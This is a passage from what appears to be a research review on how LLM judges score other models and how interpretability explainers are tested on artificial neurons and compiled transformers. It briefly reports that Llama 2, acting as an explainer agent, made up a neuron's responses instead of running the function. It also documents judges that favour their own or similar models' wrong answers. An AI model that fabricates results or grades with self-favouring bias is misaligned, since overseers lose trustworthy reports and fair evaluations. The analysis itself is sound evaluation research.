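As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The control is imperfect because a model's multiple-choice accuracy may differ from its accuracy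 in free text. Still, the result suggests that leaving the judge out of a ranking isn't enough to make the ranking fair.

### Self-preference, with and without a control

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer. Researchers therefore count how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and another model's is right.

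Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this still isn't a fair test, because a judge that failed a question may be unable to recognise the right answer to it, whoever wrote the wrong one. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. They count only the judge's extra preference for its own answer as self-preference.

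They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Some larger models still showed a clear bias. Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

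So most of the apparent self-preference is not due to authorship, but the judge's wrong verdicts still distort scores, because a judge that can't solve a question may accept wrong answers from many models. On subjective tasks such as summarising, the study also took its "true" verdicts from language models, so shared errors could affect those results. The judges it tested, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are well behind the models of late 2026.

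Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured models from their own family even when grading against a rubric (a list of specific criteria). *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products were in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the judge was slightly stricter with the model from its own company, but the difference was about one verdict in 14.

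### Preference leakage through training data

A judge may also favour a model that was trained on the judge's writing. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a stronger one, and the stronger model, or a related model, may later grade the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this raises the student's score.

"Preference Leakage" trained separate copies of a small model on the answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each gave to the same 30,000 prompts. These copies, called students, then competed on two sets of open-ended questions, with the three large models as judges. The paper's leakage score is calculated for a pair of judges. For each judge, it takes the percentage by which that judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and then it averages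 the two percentages. For example, if GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons according to GPT-4o and 40% according to Gemini, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it.

| Pair of judges | Leakage score, Mistral-7B students | Leakage score, Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

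The score depends on two judges disagreeing, so it would be near zero even if both favoured the same style equally. The bottom row therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

The leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the models that wrote the answers, and to 2.8% when the judges came from older series. It grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. It was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

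The judges could identify their students' answers little better than chance, so their bias towards those answers did not depend on recognising them. A small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82% of the time, so the training had left detectable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage for a GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to explain about half of the leakage for that pair.

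Li and colleagues also tried to remove the bias on comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a related student than its opponent. This gap was 17.8 points at first. Telling the judge about the problem didn't help (18.3), and neither did paraphrasing the answers (18.7). Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

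Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. By a standard statistical formula, ten judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the dependence between judges' errors in panels, but its methods for choosing or filtering judges need about 100 trusted labels.

Removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, also requires trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length helped on a test where length had nothing to do with quality. But on a collection of summaries where people also rated longer ones higher, the same correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

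### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Researchers can use some human labels to correct a score without knowing what causes the judge's errors. Rogan and Gladen proposed one method in epidemiology in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The method needs two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's observed acceptance rate includes the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it lets through:

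observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 66% of a model's answers, then the share of answers that are correct is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.6, or 60%. With 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, this judge would accept 540 of the correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 660, or 66%.

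The correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The correction lowers an observed rate of 5% to 2.1%, because most matches at that rate are false positives, but it leaves an observed rate of 20% at 20%.

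Researchers need human labels for some answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and too few labels can produce impossible corrected rates. In the study of product recommendations, one dataset had only three labelled products that were not in the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge does better than chance. It also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the labelled answers and the answers under test. If this last assumption holds, researchers can label answers once and reuse the estimates for other models, even if those models differ in accuracy.

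Shared errors break this assumption, because a judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose the judge above has a specificity of only 0.5 for a second model, whose mistakes resemble the judge's. This model is right 55% of the time, and the judge accepts 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 72% of its answers. Correcting with the old specificity of 0.7 gives an estimated accuracy of 70%. The second model therefore appears 10 points better than the first, although it is 5 points worse.

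Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro and measured a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's. In biology, it scored 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap in biology, so the fact that Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 belong to the same family can't fully explain the gap.

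Dividing by 0.18 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five. In the biology comparison, a correction that used the same calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing any calibration between them, but this requires extra labels and so reduces the number that sharing was expected to avoid.

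### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), estimates the judge's average error directly. The judge grades many answers, people grade a small random sample from the same source, and the judge grades that sample too:

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) on the small set

Suppose the same judge grades 10,000 answers and accepts 66%. People grade another 200 and find 120 correct. The judge rejects 12 of those 120 and accepts 24 of the 80 wrong ones. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the human grade minus the judge's grade averages (12 − 24) ÷ 200 = −0.06. The estimated share of correct answers is therefore 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60, or 60%.

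PPI's estimate is right on average even with a terrible judge, because the small labelled sample measures the judge's error. But the labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose researchers instead reused labels for another model's answers, 90% of which were right. The judge would wrongly reject 9% of that model's answers and wrongly accept 3%, so the adjustment would be +0.06 and the estimate 72%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 60%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models.

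A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's grades less weight when they predict the human grades poorly. The table compares the methods in the example, each using 200 human labels. The margins are calculated from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and in the paper by Dorner and colleagues.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
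|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | ±8.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | 60% | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.4 points |

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. For this to happen, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time, even if it can grade unlimited answers for free. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

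Rogan-Gladen is attractive because the same human labels can be used to correct the scores of several models, but this is only safe if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. PPI does not need this assumption, but it needs new labels for every model.

### The factor-of-two limit

In the example, PPI++ makes 200 human labels about as informative as 320. Dorner and colleagues asked how large this saving can get. They proved that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

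1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Having the judge grade more answers doesn't get around this limit, because only human labels can show how often its verdicts are wrong.

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. This limits the factor to 2, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

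To see why, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gives the right verdict on 900 of the answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. Half of its 200 rejections are then mistakes, so people still have to check which ones, and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead rejects 50 correct answers and accepts 50 wrong ones, the factor falls to 1.25. If it accepts every answer, it is still right 900 times, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

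The savings on real benchmarks were often smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, the savings factor was above 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the factor stayed below 2 with GPT-4 as judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the savings slightly. With this change, the factor was just above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

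A judge that is much more accurate than the evaluated model can exceed the limit. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes could in principle make each human label as useful as ten without the judge. But a judge that is only somewhat more accurate may not save many human labels. In the worked example, the judge is right 82% of the time and the model 60% of the time, yet the factor is only 1.6.

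The judge doesn't need to be a stronger model overall if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a completed Sudoku. According to Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, models trained specially for judging often do better than larger general-purpose models and are less prone to common biases. Developers train these judges on the answers of existing models and then use them to grade newer ones, but the usual tests don't show how long the judges stay reliable.

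So the limit is tightest for the newest models, which are likely to be better than any available judge. People also find these models' answers the hardest to grade.

### When people can't supply the labels

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If people make systematic mistakes, the corrected score estimates how often people would accept the model's answers, rather than how often the answers are correct. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, and that people recognise all of those but also accept a fifth of the wrong ones because they sound convincing. PPI would then give about 68%. More labels would narrow the margin of error around 68% without bringing the estimate closer to 60%. The more of these errors a judge shared with people, the more accurate it would appear.

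The human labels can also pick up errors directly from the judge. In the study of product recommendations, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have drawn their answers towards it. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the verdict, and can reduce other human errors by hiring experts or giving people more time.

Human labels can correct a judge's scores only if the labelers know the right answers. To measure the sensitivity and specificity of a judge that scores descriptions of neurons, researchers need some descriptions that they know are right and some that they know are wrong. They have no such set for neurons in a trained network, and the surest way to get one is to build the neurons themselves, so that they know what each one does.

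## Artificial neurons built from detectors and language models

Knowing the correct answer makes automated explainers easier to grade, but some difficulty remains. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that their descriptions are open-ended and can vary a lot from run to run.

FIND, from 2023, was the first large benchmark with artificial neurons. It has more than 2,000 functions, 200 of which imitate neurons that respond to topics. According to Schwettmann and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier tried its automated procedure on 19 neuron puzzles with known answers, and another group had used 54 text modules with known topics. An overlapping team, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), applied the idea to pictures in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. They built 85 artificial vision neurons to test an explainer called MAIA.

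### A detector in the role of a neuron

MAIA is an *agent*, a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. It combines a library of functions with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. To find out what a neuron responds to, MAIA writes short programs that look up the 15 pictures with the highest activations, generate new pictures from text, or edit existing ones. It then measures the neuron's response to those pictures and revises its hypothesis.

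The artificial neurons work as follows:

1. The researchers write a short text prompt, such as "stripes".
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text describes, draws boxes around the matching parts of a picture and scores each one.
3. The program discards weak detections. It uses the detector's recommended thresholds, which are 0.3 for the box and 0.25 for the match with the text.
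4. The segmentation model SAM turns each remaining box into a precise outline, called a mask.
5. The program merges the masks and enlarges them a little, so that they look like the regions MAIA sees when it studies a real neuron. It returns the masked picture, with the detector's confidence as the activation.

There are three types of neuron. The paper gives the total as 85, although its lists add up to 88.

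| Type | Number listed | Example | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 | Stripes | Confidence that the concept is present |
| A OR B | 24 | Dog OR car | Confidence in the concept that is present, or the mean if both are |
| A only if B is present | 19 | Dog, if there is a leash | Confidence in A, but only if the detector also finds B |

The concepts come from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for neurons in seven trained vision models, so the vocabulary is realistic. However, the artificial neurons' responses come from a detector.

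### How MAIA did on its artificial neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's descriptions with those of MILAN and of eight interpretability researchers. MILAN is an older model that describes a neuron from its highest-activating pictures, without running experiments. The researchers used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons, and typically needed seven rounds of experiments for a neuron and up to 39 for a difficult one.

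Paid raters then saw the neuron's label and two descriptions, and had to choose the one that matched the label better. For the label "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Ten raters made each comparison. They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time, the human experts to MILAN 83% of the time, and MAIA to the human experts 53% of the time.

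The last figure is best read as a tie. It rests on about 210 judgments (ten raters for each of a quarter of the 85 neurons), so the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The paper reports a margin of 0.1 points, which is far too small for that many judgments. The experts also beat MILAN more clearly than MAIA did, which is odd if MAIA is as good as the experts. This is probably because the experts described only some of the neurons, so the two comparisons with MILAN cover different sets.

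A forced choice shows which description is closer to the label, but not whether either is right. MAIA's descriptions could be mediocre and still win every comparison if MILAN's were worse.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran a test that uses the neuron's responses instead of its label. For each of the three descriptions of a neuron, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for pictures that should not. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts out of all 42 that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers generated the pictures and measured the neuron's activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'. The same test works on real neurons, where MAIA's descriptions also did better than MILAN's.

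### A language model in the role of a neuron

FIND's artificial neurons respond to words. Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, receives a word with the instruction to return 1 if it is related to a certain topic and 0 if it is not. The activation is calculated from the probabilities p₁ and p₀ that Vicuna gives to the two answers:

activation = p₁ ÷ (p₀ + p₁)

If Vicuna gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other outputs, the activation is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The benchmark has 140 neurons for single topics and 60 for pairs of topics joined by OR. Vicuna also implements 75 functions that look up facts, such as the capital of a country. Some of these have an exception, such as giving no answer for countries in South America. The other 2,000 functions are ordinary code that transforms numbers or strings of letters.

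Schwettmann and colleagues checked whether Vicuna followed its instructions. For each of the 140 topics, people listed ten related words, and the researchers drew ten unrelated words from the lists for other topics. The average activation was 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones. Vicuna answered correctly 91.2% of the time on the factual functions.

The neurons differ widely by topic, which the averages don't show. The "hiking" neuron's average activation for hiking words was only 0.38. The "linguistics" neuron responded to linguistics words at almost 1.0, but it also responded to unrelated words at 0.46. Every neuron responded more strongly to related words than to unrelated ones, so no label is entirely wrong, but some are much better descriptions than others.

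The benchmark compares three ways of explaining a neuron. In the first, a language model acts as an agent and chooses which words to try. In the second, it gets the neuron's responses to a fixed list of ten words, two of them related to the neuron's topic, and can't run experiments. In the third, it starts with the list and can then run experiments. To score a description, a judge sees it with three words or three input-output pairs and has to pick the one that belongs to the function, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

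| Explainer | Topics: agent alone | Topics: list only | Topics: agent with list | Facts: agent alone | Facts: list only | Facts: agent with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 89% | 89% | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 81% | 88% | 37% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34% | 61% | 62% | 47% | 44% | 46% |

When a neuron detected a topic, the agents mainly struggled to find any word that activated it. They tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", from which they could learn nothing about a neuron for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving GPT-4 two related words raised its score from 56% to 89%. Llama 2 often made up the neuron's responses instead of running the function. These models are all several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current explainers can do.

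### A judge made from the same model

The judge in FIND is also Vicuna-13B, in a copy that Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. They rejected GPT-4 because of its cost and because OpenAI withdraws old versions, which would make scores impossible to reproduce. The 30,000 training examples were based on descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from the code of FIND's own functions.

The extra training was necessary because the original Vicuna judge, given correct descriptions of topic neurons, picked the right word only 39% of the time. With the same descriptions, GPT-4 was right 96.4% of the time and the trained copy 98.1%. The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, since the trained copy had already seen descriptions of the same functions.

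One model family thus supplies both the neuron and the judge, which could let shared errors into the scores. Schwettmann and colleagues tested the judge against people on 25 functions of each type, with three people per question. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.90 for topics and 0.89 for facts. On average, the judge gave GPT-4's descriptions of topic neurons 66.0%, while people gave them 70.8%. For facts, the judge gave 71.5% and people gave 70.0%, so there is no sign that the judge is generally too lenient.

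For topic neurons, this validation doesn't show that the descriptions fit the neurons, because the judge and the people saw only a description and three words, never the neuron's responses. Their agreement shows that the judge matches words to descriptions much as people do.

### The label and the function

One of FIND's neurons has the label "road transport". GPT-4 tried 25 words on it in four batches and concluded that the neuron responds to ground transportation vehicles. The table compares the neuron's responses to six of those words with the responses expected from the label and from a more detailed description made up for this example.

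| Word | Neuron's response | "Road transport" | "Motor vehicles on roads, with half the response for scooters and bicycles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Motorcycle | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Scooter | 0.54 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bicycle | 0.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Train | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The detailed description fits these responses much better than the label does, but it was written after the responses were known, so a fair comparison would need new words. The label fits imperfectly because "road transport" is an instruction to Vicuna, and the neuron's function is whatever Vicuna does with that instruction. Vicuna apparently did not clearly include or exclude bicycles.

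In a forced-choice test like MAIA's, raters would always prefer "road transport" to the more accurate description, because "road transport" repeats the label. The more accurate description would also lose for the neuron built from a dog detector that also responds to wolves.

FIND's word test is more lenient. The detailed description would lose few points, because someone who believes the neuron responds to motor vehicles will still choose "bicycle" over "Athena" and "skiing". But the description couldn't gain points, because the test doesn't use the difference between 0.98 and 0.41.

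A model that compares two descriptions directly can also miss fine distinctions. According to Schwettmann and colleagues, GPT-4 judged "road transportation" and "transportation" to be the same function, which is one reason they chose the word test. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news article about FIND, gives a similar example: the agent describes a neuron as selective for road transportation, and the label is "ground transportation". Trains are ground transportation but not road transportation, so the neuron's response to "train" would show which description fits better, but comparing the two phrases leaves that response out.

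The image neurons' labels also don't fully describe their behaviour. One of MAIA's test neurons has the label "orange", which could mean the fruit or the colour. Only the detector's responses can show which is right, but the raters saw only the word. The OR neurons also behave in a way that their labels don't suggest. Suppose the "dog OR car" neuron gets a picture in which the detector finds a dog with a confidence of 0.8. If MAIA adds a car that the detector finds with a confidence of 0.4, the program returns the mean, and the activation falls to 0.6. A careful experimenter might reasonably conclude from this that cars suppress the neuron, but that description would score badly against the label.

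Schwettmann and colleagues warn that Vicuna's biases may show up in the artificial neurons built from it. For instance, the "mathematics" neuron might respond more strongly to "men" than to "women". People hope interpretability research will discover this kind of bias in real networks, but the benchmark gives no credit for finding it, because it only tests for biases that the researchers put in deliberately.

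The prompt is the only thing researchers know about MAIA's test neurons that they don't know about real ones, though MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes the test neurons as systems with "known ground-truth behaviors". Researchers can easily check how well the prompt describes the neuron by testing how well it predicts the neuron's responses, the same test they apply to the explainers' descriptions. If it predicts them poorly, the answer key needs correcting before anyone uses it to rank explainers.

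### Only concepts that the detector can find

Rott Shaham and colleagues reduced the gap between label and function by checking by hand that Grounding DINO and SAM could consistently find every concept in the test set. If the detector can't recognise stripes, a neuron labelled "stripes" is useless. But this check also limits the benchmark to neurons whose concepts these models can consistently find.

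Rott Shaham and colleagues identify two kinds of behaviour in real neurons that the detector can't imitate. Some neurons detect edges, a low-level operation that doesn't correspond to any object. Others respond to a visual pattern shared by very different things, such as the wheel-and-spoke arrangement of flower petals and bicycle tyres. The researchers suggest that a newer segmentation model, such as SEEM, might allow richer labels.

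The concepts had already gone through another filter because they came from human-written descriptions, and a neuron that nobody could describe was unlikely to contribute a usable concept. The remaining concepts are things with short names that a detector can find from text. MAIA's other tools presumably work best on the same things, since image generators and vision-language models also learn from captioned pictures.

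A benchmark built only from detectable concepts could rank explainers in the wrong order. Suppose a detector could imitate 40% of the neurons in a real network. Explainer A describes 90% of those neurons correctly but only 10% of the others, while Explainer B describes 80% and 50% correctly. On the benchmark, A scores 90% and B scores 80%. Across the whole network, A describes 42% of the neurons correctly and B describes 62%. Adding more neurons of the same kind to the benchmark wouldn't reveal that B is better overall.

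The prompts narrow the task further by telling MAIA that a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, which it should then list with "OR" between them. This is sensible advice for real neurons, but it also reveals the exact form of the answer for the 24 OR neurons. Real polysemantic neurons don't have to follow such a rule, and features in superposition interfere with each other in ways that a list joined by OR doesn't capture.

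### Later artificial models

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version of this approach in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They built 130 artificial classifiers that each depend on something they shouldn't. One detects birds but responds more strongly if the bird is on a beach, and another detects ties but responds more strongly to ties worn by men.

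Each classifier combines two models. Grounding DINO looks for the object, and if it finds none, the program returns a low random score. If it finds the object, a second model checks the attribute. SigLIP checks colours, materials and settings, and FairFace, a face classifier, checks age and gender. The program returns the full detection score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it is not. The researchers can make the classifier's dependence on the attribute easier or harder to discover by changing the size of the reduction.

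The explainer, SAIA, works like MAIA but tests its own conclusions. Once it has a hypothesis, a separate language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should get high scores and ten that should get low ones. If the scores don't separate clearly enough, SAIA revises the hypothesis and runs more experiments, for up to ten rounds, though most runs ended after two to four.

Li and colleagues replaced MAIA's human raters with GPT-4, which chose SAIA's descriptions over competing descriptions about 60% of the time when the dependence was strong. They also measured how often a description correctly predicted whether a new picture would get a high or a low score. In this second test they also scored the true label, as a check on the answer key requires, but they treated its result as the best possible score. A description that also covered SigLIP's mistakes could score higher.

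The image generator is another source of error, and it can hide what the explainer is looking for. When SAIA requested a picture of a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always produced a man. With few pictures of women for comparison, it is hard to detect that a tie classifier responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues varied the proportion of men, and SAIA found the right answer at every proportion, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men. In another test, they replaced half of SAIA's picture prompts with blank ones, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of those trials.

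Another ten classifiers depend on two attributes each. Five require both, for example a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five require at least one. The table shows how many attributes each agent found.

| Classifiers | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required | MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both attributes required | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
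| Either attribute enough | MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With only five classifiers in each group, the rates are very rough. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Li and colleagues' more convincing explanation for why the agents did badly on the "either" classifiers is that they mistook related properties for the real ones. For the bench that had to be wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred traditional park benches in natural settings, which are often made of wood. Li and colleagues also suggest that the agents stopped once they had found one attribute, but that can't be the main reason, since both agents found neither attribute in three of the five cases.

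*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label the visual concepts in its networks, with a limit of 25 rounds of experiments per concept. These concepts have no built-in correct labels, so the case for trusting the agent's labels rests partly on its performance on artificial neurons.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead defines a neuron by a formula, without using any model. An imaginary concept is present in 0.2% of inputs. The neuron's activation is a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 if the concept is present, and mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 if it is absent. Because no detector can mislabel an input, the researchers can work out what score each method would give with unlimited data, then measure how quickly its scores approach that value.

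Even this neuron is hard to describe because its concept is so rare. Only about 4% of the inputs with an activation above 1 contain the concept, and an explainer that relied on the strongest activations would get mostly noise. The formula also isn't tied to actual images or text, so it can be used to test scoring rules but not an explainer such as MAIA.

### Why a failure can tell more than a success

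Benchmarks built from artificial neurons can be useful even if most of these criticisms are right. An explainer that can't describe a neuron that responds to one nameable thing is unlikely to explain a real neuron that has no simple description. Schwettmann and colleagues take this view of FIND, which they call a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. On this view, a low score is a reason to distrust an explainer, but the test is too easy for a high score to show that the explainer works on real neurons.

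The argument works well for some of FIND's numeric functions. One of them stays at 9.7 for low inputs, falls steeply around an input of 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5. It then wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0 and equals 0.7 for all positive numbers. The function is a line of code, so the answer key can't be wrong, and GPT-4's description contradicts data it had already collected. A model that makes this mistake would probably also misread data from a real network.

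But the argument holds only if the artificial case is easier than the real one in every way that affects the result, and FIND's topic neurons don't always meet that condition. GPT-4 described only 56% of them successfully when it had to find the right words by itself. With a real neuron, researchers can usually run a large collection of text through the network and show the explainer what activated the neuron most. GPT-4 had no such examples for the artificial neurons, which made them harder to describe, and most of the failures disappeared when it got two related words. The low score is a good reason to give an agent examples before it searches, but it gives little reason to doubt the descriptions the agent writes when it has them.

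A failure doesn't count against the explainer if the label is inaccurate. Nor does it count if the averaging in MAIA's OR neurons misled the explainer, unless real neurons do something similar. It is worth comparing a sample of the failed descriptions with the neuron's actual responses before treating a low score as a weakness in the explainer.

Even within the benchmark, a high score does not show that a description is complete. GPT-4 almost always missed the exceptions built into FIND's factual functions. For example, it described a function as giving the capital of any country, although the function returned no capital for countries in South America. Only two of the ten test questions came from that region, so a description that missed the exception could still get at least eight right. Functions with exceptions even scored slightly higher than those without. An explainer that overlooks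 a real network's behaviour in rare cases would score just as well on a test like this.

FIND also tests only what an explainer can learn from inputs and outputs. Schwettmann and colleagues note that most interpretability research studies how the parts inside a network work together. Looking inside the road transport neuron would not help with this, because the neuron is a single instruction to Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows how Vicuna carries it out.

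## Known mechanisms planted inside networks

To test methods for examining a network's internals, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. They can compile a program into weights, train a new network to copy a known algorithm, or teach an existing language model a new rule.

All the networks in this section are transformers, the type of network used in chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform each token's list separately. A *circuit* is a set of these components that together carry out a task.

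### Tracr: a program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer without training. The program must be written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each token's value separately becomes an MLP, and one that collects values from other tokens becomes an attention head.

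Their main example computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position. In outline, the compiler does the following:

1. It draws a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each step can produce.
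2. It translates each step into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
3. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each step comes after the steps it depends on.
4. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weights.

The resulting network for this program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share, so researchers know what every number in the network means.

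Compiled models are a weak test because they are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. A method that simply looked for the few non-zero weights would do well on compiled models and fail on any real model. Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing them into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that compresses the residual stream, penalizing any change in the output or in any layer's result. The example above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The compressed network dropped inputs that the task doesn't need, such as the identity of the letters "a" and "c", and some of its remaining features overlapped.

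The compressed version of a network compiled to sort numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original used a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly. A benchmark that used those labels would give a lower score to an interpretability method that correctly described the new encoding.

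### InterpBench: training a network to match an algorithm

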